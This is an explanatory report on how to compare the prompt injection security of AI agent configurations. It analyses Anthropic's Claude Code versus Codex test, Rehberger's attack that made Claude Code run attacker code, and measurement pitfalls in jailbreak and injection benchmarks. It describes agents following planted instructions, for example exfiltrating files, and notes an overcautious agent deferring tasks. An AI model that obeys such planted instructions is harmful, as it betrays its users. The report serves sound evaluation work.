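# Reporting standards for claims that one AI agent configuration is more secure than another

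## What it means to say one agent is more secure than another

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. An agent reads material that strangers wrote and can send messages, run programs or spend money, so an attacker who controls some of that material may be able to steer what the agent does. Developers, vendors and researchers test agents against such attacks and often announce that one agent resists them better than another. Their usual evidence is the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each agent. A reporting standard would set out what anyone who publishes these percentages must state alongside them.

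Most of these tests concern prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in content the agent reads and meant to make it act against its user. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's unread email. One message comes from an attacker, and it contains a sentence telling the reader to send the user's files to an outside address. The agent receives the user's request and the attacker's sentence in the same stream of text, and it may carry out both. Today's agents generally merge a developer's trusted instructions with whatever data the task requires into one input, and attackers exploit the lack of separation, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.)

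To test this, testers build scenarios, each of which combines a user task, an environment, an attack and an attacker's goal. In the email example, these are the email summary, a simulated inbox, the planted sentence and the theft of files. A run is one execution of a scenario. Language models can behave differently each time, so a tester may run the same scenario many times and see the attack succeed in only some runs.

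The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of attacks, so it depends heavily on how attacks are counted. CAISI tried five malicious tasks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and found an average success rate of 57% when the attacker had one attempt at each task. With 25 attempts at each task, the average for the same agent rose to 80%.

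A tester always attacks a configuration, meaning everything that fixes the agent's behaviour in the test: the model and its version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools, the permissions, the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before acting) and any added safeguards. The model alone does not determine the result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures from Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 5. Across 129 browser scenarios, the attack success rate was zero with Anthropic's protective software switched on and 3.7% with it off. Without that software, another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, did better than Opus 5, at 0.93%. Anyone ranking the two models would have to say which configuration the ranking refers to.

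Hardening is a change to a configuration meant to make attacks fail more often. In 2026, Anthropic hardened a safeguard with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and passed the successful ones to Anthropic, which strengthened the safeguard mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The safeguard now caught about half of those it had previously missed, and it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over all the attacks, seen and unseen, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The meaning of "more secure" is fairly clear here because only one part of one product changed. Comparisons between rival products are harder to interpret.

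### The August 2026 comparison of Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on 7 August 2026, compares the two as part of its case for the new default.

That setting, auto mode, concerns permissions. A coding agent can ask its user before each risky action, but users tire of this, and they approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode has a second model, the classifier, review actions in the user's place and block those that go beyond the request or seem to come from hostile content. The bypassPermissions setting removes nearly all of these checks.

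Some Codex settings look parallel but work differently. Codex runs commands in a sandbox that limits which files and network connections they can reach. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Auto-review sends requests to exceed those limits to a reviewing agent, while actions already allowed inside the sandbox run without extra review. Full Access removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack both products. The firm used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic did not have before the test, and ran each one ten times against each configuration, for 720 runs per configuration. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as data theft, financial fraud or phishing for passwords.

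| Configuration | Model | Reasoning effort | Successful runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, each | high | 0 of 720 | 0% |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | average over Anthropic's latest models | high | about 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | max | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | max | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

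Anthropic published the Codex and bypassPermissions results as percentages. The counts in those rows were calculated from the percentages and the number of runs, assuming the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models.

Anthropic attached several conditions to these figures that affect what they can support. The attacks originally targeted an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which is not among those in the results. The attacks were therefore new to every model tested, but attacks built for one model may not work equally well on all the others. Both agents used the same browser integration, written by Trajectory Labs, so the results do not reflect the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic advises treating the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of everything that might protect a real user.

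The models also ran at different reasoning efforts. Sol ran at "max", which Anthropic chose to test it at its highest level, and the Claude models ran at "high". Anthropic gives no result for Sol at a lower level, so a reader cannot tell whether the extra effort made it easier or harder to attack. Anthropic tested Claude Code v2.1.205 and Codex v0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July. It adds in a footnote that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before publication, and that this could change the results.

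The rows for the less protected modes are more informative than the zeros. With no classifier, the Claude models let through roughly two attacks in more than two thousand. Auto mode could hardly improve on that, so this test shows very little about what auto mode adds, although Anthropic presents the test under a heading about auto mode reducing the risk of prompt injection. Auto-review had far more room to reduce successful attacks. Successes against Sol fell from 137 under Full Access to 42 under Auto-review, a cut of about 70%, though switching between those modes normally restores the sandbox as well as adding the reviewer. Most of the gap between the two products was present without either company's reviewer, which fits Anthropic's advice to read the figures as a measurement of models.

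Some of Anthropic's staff made broader claims than the post did. Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, interviewed two of them in public the month before the post was published. One, Cat Wu, told him that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". After publication the other, Thariq Shihipar, suggested that a better title would have announced the defeat of the "lethal trifecta", Willison's name for an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but he wanted more independent confirmation on prompt injection.

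### Rehberger's attack on auto mode

A contrary result came before the end of the month from Johann Rehberger, a security researcher with a long record of finding flaws in AI agents. He built an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode and tried three variants five times each. Each variant got the agent to run an attacker's code on the user's machine in three or four of its five runs (60% to 80%). The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he considered the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

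Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him that the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature that relies on a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic likewise warns in its published documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Rehberger advises users to isolate the agent by running it in a sandbox and restricting its network connections.

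Trajectory Labs recorded zero successes in 720 runs, while Rehberger reported a success rate of up to 80%. These results are compatible because the two tests measured different things. Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed collection of 72 attacks, prepared with an older model in mind, would get through. Rehberger tested whether one skilled person who studied this particular product could build an attack that usually works. A very low success rate in the first test does not limit how high the rate could be in the second. The 80% figure also does not estimate the share of all attacks that would succeed against auto mode, since Rehberger developed his method until it worked and did not sample from the attacks in circulation.

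The attacks also differed in kind. Willison (2026) at first discussed Rehberger's work as a defeat for Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Prompted by a reader, he then added a correction that the model never follows malicious instructions from the website, so the attack is not prompt injection in the classic sense. A defence could stop every planted instruction and still fail against Rehberger's method. The correction partly defends Anthropic's claims, but it helps the user much less, because their computer has run an attacker's code either way.

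Rehberger's result also does not change the ranking of the two products. He targeted Claude Code, and a finding about one product cannot show that it is weaker than another. Codex might have resisted an equal effort or failed sooner. The result does undermine the claim about having mitigated every attack, because that claim was about Claude Code alone and a single reliable counterexample is enough to damage it.

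### Counts, inferences and verdicts

Much of the confusion in this episode comes from running together three statements that need different support.

The descriptive claim is that, in these runs and on these versions, attacks succeeded 0 times in 720 against each Claude model in auto mode and 42 times in 720 against Sol in Auto-review. To accept it, a reader has to trust that Trajectory Labs ran the tests as described and judged success correctly. Rehberger's work does not affect this claim, which will stay true even after both companies replace every component.

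The inferential statement is that attacks in general, or at least other attacks like these, succeed less often against Claude Code than against Codex. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction for ordinary AI tests in its publication AI 800-3. According to a summary by the news site ExecutiveGov, "benchmark accuracy" measures performance on a fixed set of questions, while "generalized accuracy" estimates performance across a broader population of similar questions. Here, the 72 attack scenarios are the fixed set. Each was run ten times, but how well the results support a conclusion about similar scenarios depends more on the 72 scenarios than on the 720 runs.

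The NIST distinction was not designed for attackers who adapt. NIST worked with 22 language models and three popular benchmarks, and benchmark questions don't change when models get better at answering them, whereas attackers read about a new defence and try something else. "Similar attacks" may therefore be the wrong population, and more runs on the same scenarios would not reveal this. Rehberger's result is the clearest evidence here. The inference can also fail on the defender's side. A conclusion about Codex v0.144.5 with a test-built browser integration may not hold for the version released a week before the post appeared, or for an agent using OpenAI's own browser extension.

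"More secure" is an evaluative claim that depends on judgements a success rate doesn't include, such as how much each kind of harm matters. CAISI's average of 57% covered five tasks. One was sending an innocuous email to a stranger, and another was stealing a user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. An agent that often does the first and never the second could have a worse average than another agent and still be the better choice for almost everyone.

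A security comparison also needs to account for how much useful work the protection prevents, because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero. Anthropic does not report how many of the legitimate user tasks in the 72 scenarios each agent completed, so the comparison cannot show whether either product resisted attacks by refusing requests.

A verdict also needs an alternative to compare with, and Anthropic's post uses more than one. In a separate experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. On that evidence, auto mode is safer than a tired human, though it still let through 11% of plainly dangerous commands. The same post reports no successful prompt injections, but a prompt injection has to get past the model before it reaches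 the classifier, whereas the experiment tested only whether the classifier recognises a dangerous command.

Someone choosing between the two products in August 2026 could reasonably have accepted the descriptive statement and leaned towards the inference for common, untargeted prompt injections. The evidence was too weak for a general verdict, and weakest for anyone a capable attacker might target.

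### Reporting standards and testing standards

A testing standard can improve such claims by prescribing what testers must do, and a reporting standard can improve them by prescribing what testers must state, whatever they did. Most of CAISI's advice is about testing, such as developing new attacks against the system under test and trying each attack repeatedly. NIST gives reporting advice when it urges evaluators to define explicitly which kind of accuracy they measured but leaves the choice to them.

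The Claude Code and Codex comparison would fail a testing standard that required attacks optimised against every configuration compared, because its attacks were optimised against a model that was not in the results. It would do fairly well under a reporting standard. Anthropic disclosed the original target of the attacks, the shared browser integration, the unequal reasoning effort, the version numbers and the newer Auto-review, and most of the objections above rest on those disclosures. However, the comparison omits a figure for legitimate tasks and names Codex's permission mode without the sandbox setting beneath it.

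A reporting standard is easier to agree on because researchers who dispute what a fair attack is can still agree that a report should state which attacks the testers used. The standard also need not change each time someone invents a new type of attack. However, a poor test fully complies if the report describes it honestly. Anthropic put the zero in the body of its post and its warning about the newer Auto-review in a footnote, which a reporting standard would allow unless it also specified where such information must appear.

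## Making the two success rates measure the same thing

A reporting standard must first define what the percentage refers to, because testers use "attack success rate" for several different quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published success rates often are not comparable. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) imply that they are in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, a review of 274 papers that found a lack of "universally comparable metrics beyond attack success rate".

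Suppose that in a medical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% of patients on the standard one are alive after three years. The doctors use these percentages to estimate three-year survival under each treatment in a wider population that includes future patients. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. If the doctors had measured survival at two years for the new treatment and at three years for the old one, the estimands would differ, and adding more patients would not make the comparison valid.

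Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Comparing the estimands must make sense, a condition they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must validly measure its own estimand. Confidence intervals address neither condition because they describe only sampling uncertainty.

### Defining the estimand

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, control and resources. Chouldechova and colleagues formalize this as a probabilistic threat model, M = (s, D, C). The success criterion, s, returns 1 if a system's response to a request is truly undesirable and 0 if it is not. It represents the verdict of an expert applying the stated policy, which may differ from that of the program that scores the test. The goal distribution, D, describes what attackers try to achieve and how common each goal is. The conditions, C, cover the attacker's constraints,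 resources and information, such as whether they can practise on the target itself or only on another model.

The paper is mainly about jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chat model answer requests it should refuse. For a prompt injection test, D becomes a distribution over scenarios. The simplest estimand is then the probability that one run of a scenario drawn from D, under conditions C, ends in an action that meets s. If two tests differ in s, D or C, their rates may estimate different things even when the testers made no mistakes.

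Differences in s are easy to miss when both tests claim to measure safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the same 18 models through three benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that its user requests, but nearly the worst on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent follows instructions planted in content. GPT-4.1-nano had the best score on InjecAgent and was in the bottom half on AgentHarm, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either model as the safest of the 18 by citing only one benchmark.

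The mix of scenarios matters as much. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, attacked DeepSeek Chat through several channels. The attack failed in all 24 runs where the planted instruction sat in the agent's stored memory and succeeded in all 8 runs where it arrived in a tool's output. These samples are small, but the difference is large. Across all channels, the success rate was 25% (17 of 68 runs), a figure that mostly reflects how many runs Wang gave each channel.

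A test set can also misrepresent the population it is meant to represent. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study, which counted a system as breached if it answered them. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they found that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable.

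### One attempt or several hundred

The number of attempts is one of the test conditions, and it can change a success rate more than most defences do. If each attempt on a scenario succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.01, this is 1% for one attempt, 22% for 25, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. For harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 with their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 with an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control randomness in the model's output. For each request, the researchers sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising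 one for the judge. For GCG, they refined a string of characters to add to the request over 500 steps and then sampled a single response.

As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, 0.89 therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while 0.31 estimates how often a single response is harmful. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but these figures cannot establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have used 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced along the way.

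They also reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 samples for every request under every setting. The one-attempt success rate stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance of success to a small one, and 49 attempts are enough for a small chance to produce a success. In a further test on the 7B model, repeating each plain request 50 times at a high temperature produced at least one success for 0.83 of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 0.88 on that model, although with a different judge.

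A reader therefore cannot work out the many-attempt rate from the one-attempt rate. Suppose that attacks on agent A always succeed in 12% of scenarios and never in the others, while each attack on agent B has a 5% chance of succeeding in any scenario. With one attempt per scenario, the rates are 12% for A and 5% for B, so B looks more secure. With 25 attempts, A's rate is still 12%, but B's is 72%.

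Real agents show some of this unevenness. If every scenario in the CAISI test had the average 57% chance of success per attempt, 25 independent attempts would have breached practically all of them. The actual figure was 80%, which suggests that in some scenarios almost every attempt failed. This variation is not visible in a pooled count of runs. With ten runs per scenario, the 42 successful runs against Codex in Auto-review could have come from as few as five of the 72 scenarios or as many as 42.

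The right number of attempts depends on the deployment. An attacker can easily send someone 25 emails, but may get only one chance with a web page that the agent visits once. Both configurations should be tested with the same number of attempts, and the report should state that number and include both the success rate per run and the share of scenarios breached at least once.

### When the judge is wrong

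The judge is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. Judges make mistakes, and mistakes that fall unevenly on two configurations can create a difference between equally secure systems. Let a be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of genuine successes that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it also marks as successes. Then:

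expected reported rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with two systems that attackers breach equally often. The TPR and FPR values below follow from their other figures.

| System | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.46 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.60 |

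Identical systems appear to differ by 14 points, and reporting that the judge is 80% accurate on both would not reveal the problem. Judges do make uneven errors in practice. In one study, two judges frequently mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

False positives matter most when the true success rate is low, as it now is for the best-defended agents. If a system's true success rate is 1%, a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.02 would report about 2.9% on average, and roughly two thirds of the reported successes would be false.

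Repeated attempts increase the effect of a judge's false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, then 392 attempts against a system that never fails will produce at least one "success" 98% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that an attack which samples many responses and keeps the most harmful-looking one benefited disproportionately from false positives. The judges' errors varied with the attack, the model and the topic, and on average the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. This average applies to hard cases, because the human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful.

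The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured success rate. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) had several judges score the same responses. Three general-purpose language models detected between 6% and 65% of the genuine successes. A classifier trained for the task detected 97%, but about one in six of the successes it reported was false. Gao recommends publishing such figures for every judge, measured on a human-labelled sample.

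Judging an agent may be easier than judging a chat model, because the judge can often look for a concrete action. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) checked two judges of agent attacks against the record of each run and agreed with 94% and 98% of their verdicts. Every error it found was a failed attack counted as a success, so the judges overstated the attack success rate.

A tester who knows the error rates can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula, which amounts to solving the equation above for a:

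true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for system B. Both equal 0.50, so the false gap disappears. But the tester needs human labels for each system separately. If the tester measured the judge's errors only on system B and applied them to both, system A's corrected rate would be (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 0.27, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23.

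Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case on ordinary exam questions where applying the same correction to two models reversed their order with high confidence. He suggests checking whether TPR − FPR differs between the models, but warns that finding no difference is not enough to justify sharing a correction. The example above supports this warning, since TPR − FPR is 0.60 for both systems.

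### Checking what the agent did

Instead of a model judge, a program can inspect the agent's environment after the run. AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich, simulates email, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. Its checks test whether, for example, the email was sent or the money was transferred, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains. Such checks apply the same rule to every model and ignore writing style.

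Attack-success checks can be too strict. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes an AgentDojo attack that aims to copy all of a user's unread emails to the attacker. If a single email is missing, the check records a failed attack, even if the attacker received all the others. *Render Before Reading* (2026) notes that a transfer to the wrong account also counts as a failed attack, even if the agent was trying to do what the attacker asked. This could bias a comparison between models, because an agent that obeys attackers but gets the details wrong would look more secure than a more competent one that obeys them equally often.

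State checks also contain ordinary errors. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong, because the agent had done the task or the task was broken. The share varied widely between benchmarks. It was 17.5% for OSWorld, which checks the final state of a computer, and zero in 24 runs for WorkArena, which checks business records. The audit covered only recorded failures on legitimate tasks, so it does not provide an error rate for attacks.

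Checking only which tool the agent used is even riskier. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a test suite in which the attacker's target was sometimes a tool that the user's task also required. An agent that ignored the attack and completed the user's task could be counted as compromised.

Even with a sound check, the success rate depends on what counts as success. Agent Security Bench (ASB) offers the agent a malicious tool alongside its normal ones and counts the attack as successful if the agent calls it. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) also calculated a "committed" rate, which excludes runs where the agent refused at any point. GPT-5-mini's rate was 47.6% under ASB's rule and 36.7% under the committed rule, while Claude Haiku 4.5's was 23.0% and 20.9%. The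 change of rule alone shrank the gap between the models from about 25 points to 16.

A state check is usually the better primary judge where the harm leaves a trace, such as a payment or a deleted file. Testers should count attempted but unfinished attacks separately, and people should review a sample of verdicts from each configuration.

### Runs that measured nothing

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to security, and many test programs have no separate category for them. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found an extreme case in the ASB benchmark. In four of their runs, the software that formats messages for the model rejected all 400 requests. No request reached a model, but ASB still reported an attack success rate of 0%.

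Partial failures are harder to spot. The same paper reports a test of delimiters, a defence that puts markers around the user's task, on the model Mistral-Nemo-12B. ASB reported a success rate of 30.5% without the defence and 30.0% with it, so it seemed to do nothing. But between 64 and 71 of the 400 defended cases had failed because of the same formatting problem. Among the 320 cases that reached the model every time, the success rate was 30.3% without the defence and 35.6% with it.

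An attack can also be missing from the test. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* examined a suite in which a mismatched text label kept 39 of 43 attacks from entering the environment. The scenarios still ran and counted as attacks the agent had faced.

Bounite and Iklassov propose a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that end in a technical error before they measure anything. They still count a run as a failed attack if the agent worked normally and chose not to use any tools. A request blocked by the provider's own security filter is also a failed attack, because the filter is part of the configuration, but the report should identify the filter as the cause. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) points out that a success rate cannot show whether the model recognised an attack or another layer stopped it.

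Leaving out inconclusive runs is reasonable when they are few and equally common in both configurations. Otherwise, the remaining runs may be unrepresentative. In the 18-model comparison by Wang and colleagues, the share of usable outputs on InjecAgent ranged from 38.7% to 100%, so they also calculated each result twice more, counting all unusable outputs first as safe and then as successful attacks. If 38.7% of outputs were usable and 10% of those showed a successful attack, the overall success rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 65%.

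The strictest test of a claim that one configuration is more secure than another is to count all of the first configuration's inconclusive runs as successful attacks and all of the second's as failed attacks. If the first still has the lower attack success rate, the inconclusive runs could not reverse the ranking.

### The same threat under another name

The agent reads tool names before it acts, even though they may look like a detail of the test software. Karamchandani and colleagues measured the effect of these names in 28,904 runs across three benchmarks. They changed what the agent saw while keeping the task, the attacker's objective, the harmful action and the scoring rule fixed.

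Many of ASB's malicious tools have names that reveal their purpose, such as DNSPoisoning. Replacing these with neutral names, such as DNSConfiguration, raised the committed success rate by 11.7 points for GPT-5-mini and 13.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. On the MCPTox benchmark, where most names were already neutral, adding alarming names cut the success rate by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 4.1 for Haiku. On AgentDojo, where attacks misuse ordinary tools, an alarming name changed GPT-4o-mini's rate by only half a point.

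Only part of the effect comes from models avoiding tools that sound dangerous. On MCPTox, harmless names matched to the alarming ones in length and format produced 8.5 points of the 11.0-point effect for GPT-5-mini. The authors caution that some of the new ASB names may have changed what the tools appeared to do.

How to treat this sensitivity depends on who chooses the name. An attacker who supplies a malicious tool will pick a harmless name, which takes no extra effort, so the relevant rate is the highest one across the names tested. If the test designer chose the name, the spread across names shows how much the result depends on that choice.

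Bounite and Iklassov found that the order of the tools can reverse a ranking, though Karamchandani and colleagues did not test whether renaming can. ASB's malicious tools have names that begin with capital letters, while its ordinary tools have lower-case names. Standard computer sorting puts capitals first, so the malicious tool is at the top of an alphabetical list. Moving from reverse alphabetical to alphabetical order raised the number of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 118 to 193 out of 400, or almost 19 points. Llama and Mistral-Nemo-12B were 0.4 points apart in reverse alphabetical order, but Llama looked 12.6 points more vulnerable in alphabetical order. Two other pairs of models swapped places between the two orders.

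Both configurations need to be tested with the same names and order, but this is not enough, because one model may be more sensitive to the names or the order than the other. Testers can shuffle the order across runs and repeat at least part of the test with different names.

### Security and useful work

Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. A report needs to include it alongside the attack success rate because real defences can make an agent refuse more tasks, including legitimate ones.

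Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that wraps the user's task in a warning about malicious instructions. On Mistral-Nemo-12B, it cut the attack success rate by about 26 points, but it also cut the share of cases in which the agent used any tool from 94.6% to 40.8%. In 69% of the attacks that the defence stopped, the agent called no tool. Some of the improvement was real, since the attack success rate among cases where the agent used a tool also fell, from 32.8% to 11.9%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same defence reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 50.5% to 17.0%, a loss that few users would accept and that the attack success rate does not measure.

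An agent can also be inactive without any added defence. In tests for *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under the default system prompt. The researchers saw in the records that it often put off financial actions when the instructions were incomplete, so they told it that it had enough information to act. Comparing it under the default prompt with an agent that acts more readily would not have separated caution about vague requests from resistance to attack.

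*SecOPD* (2026) describes the three figures that AgentDojo reports: the share of user tasks completed with no attack present, the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate. The last two need not add up to 100%, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. A user who checked only that their own task was done would miss the attack. Wang found that GPT-4o-mini completed 90% of its tasks and carried out 53% of the attacks.

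Utility measured under attack cannot replace utility measured without an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an AgentDojo example in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose details the planted instruction has overwritten. No agent could complete that task, however well it resisted the attack. Faults in the legitimate tasks can also distort the utility figure. The test suite described in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* lacked files that some tasks needed, and the scoring attributed the resulting errors to the defence.

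If one configuration has a lower attack success rate and at least equal utility, the comparison is straightforward. If its utility is lower, the choice depends on what the user needs, and a report should not use the lower attack success rate to claim that the configuration is better overall.

### What the report must specify

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims state task performance, attack outcomes, software versions, permissions, computing budget and the exact boundary between trusted and untrusted material. Because of the problems above, such claims should also give more detail about the measurement itself.

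| Field | What to state for each configuration |
|---|---|
| Claim | The estimand in one sentence, including the wider set of attacks and tasks it covers |
| Success criterion | The exact action or change that counts, and how attempted, partial and refused actions count |
| Scenarios | The number for each attacker's goal and each channel, with separate results |
| Conditions | What the attacker knows and controls, and which system they could practise on |
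| Attempts | Attempts per scenario, success rate per run, and share of scenarios breached at least once |
| Judge | The rule or model used, with its true and false positive rates on a human-labelled sample |
| Inconclusive runs | Their number and causes, confirmation that the attacks reached the agent, and the success rate with these runs counted each way |
| Presentation | Tool names, descriptions and order, with results under at least one alternative |
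| Benign utility | Legitimate tasks completed with and without an attack, and the share of runs in which the agent used any tool |

To fill in these fields, testers need to keep a record of every run, including the scenario, the attempt number, the agent's actions, the judge's verdict and any error. The suite in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* had saved only overall percentages, which leaves no way to tell which verdicts were wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their case study because the logged data from earlier work was not detailed enough to reanalyse. With a record of each run, a reader who prefers a stricter success criterion or a different number of attempts can often recalculate the comparison without repeating the test.

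## Confidence intervals when attacks are repeated and successes are rare

If Trajectory Labs repeated its 720 runs against Codex, it would probably get a slightly different attack success rate. With different scenarios, the rate could change much more. A confidence interval describes how far an estimate may be from the true value because of this kind of chance variation. The text of Anthropic's August post gives no intervals for the comparison, so the ones below are calculated from the published rates and numbers of runs.

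### What a 95% interval means

The same post contains an easier case. In the experiment on permission prompts, 143 of 1,053 paid testers stopped the dangerous command, which is 13.6%. Each tester contributed one result, and no tester influenced another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the usual formula for language model tests with many independent questions:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

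The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the rate typically varies between samples, and n is the number of independent results. For the testers, the formula gives an interval of 11.5% to 15.6%.

If researchers repeated this study many times with new testers and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, provided the formula works. This does not mean the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 11.5% and 15.6%, although people often read it that way. A Bayesian credible interval does have that meaning, but it requires a prior, an assumption about how plausible each possible rate was before the test.

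### Why the usual formula fails near zero

The formula approximates the distribution of the sample rate with a bell curve centered on the true rate. When successes are few, the actual distribution is lopsided, and the standard error is estimated from almost no information. The table shows three methods applied to the August results, with every run treated as independent for now.

| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact binomial |
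|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Auto-review: 42 of 720 | 4.1% to 7.5% | 4.3% to 7.8% | 4.2% to 7.8% |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions: about 2 of 2,160 | −0.04% to 0.22% | 0.03% to 0.34% | 0.01% to 0.33% |
| Claude Code, auto mode: 0 of 720 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.53% | 0% to 0.51% |

The usual formula is adequate for Codex. For bypassPermissions, its interval includes impossible negative success rates, and for auto mode, its interval implies perfect certainty. If the true rate were 0.1%, 720 independent runs would produce no successes about 49% of the time. The formula would then give a zero-width interval that missed the true rate, so its "95%" intervals would contain the true rate only about half the time.

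Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such formulas on simulated evaluations where they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, averaged over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. They advise against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Miller had recommended the formula only for large numbers of questions, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The advice is still relevant to security tests, which often have few scenarios and rates close to zero.

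The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate p that satisfies

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error now depends on the candidate rate p, so it stays above zero even when the observed rate is zero. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution directly. It excludes a candidate rate only if that rate would produce a result at least as low as the one observed, or at least as high, less than 2.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The choice between Wilson and exact intervals hardly matters for the August results.

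### What zero successes can establish

For a zero result, the usual question is how high the true rate could be. If each run succeeds independently with probability U, the probability of no successes in n runs is (1 − U)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for U gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 720 runs, U is about 0.42%, lower than the 0.51% in the table because a one-sided bound puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. A report should therefore state which kind of bound it uses. A good approximation to U is 3/n, known as the rule of three.

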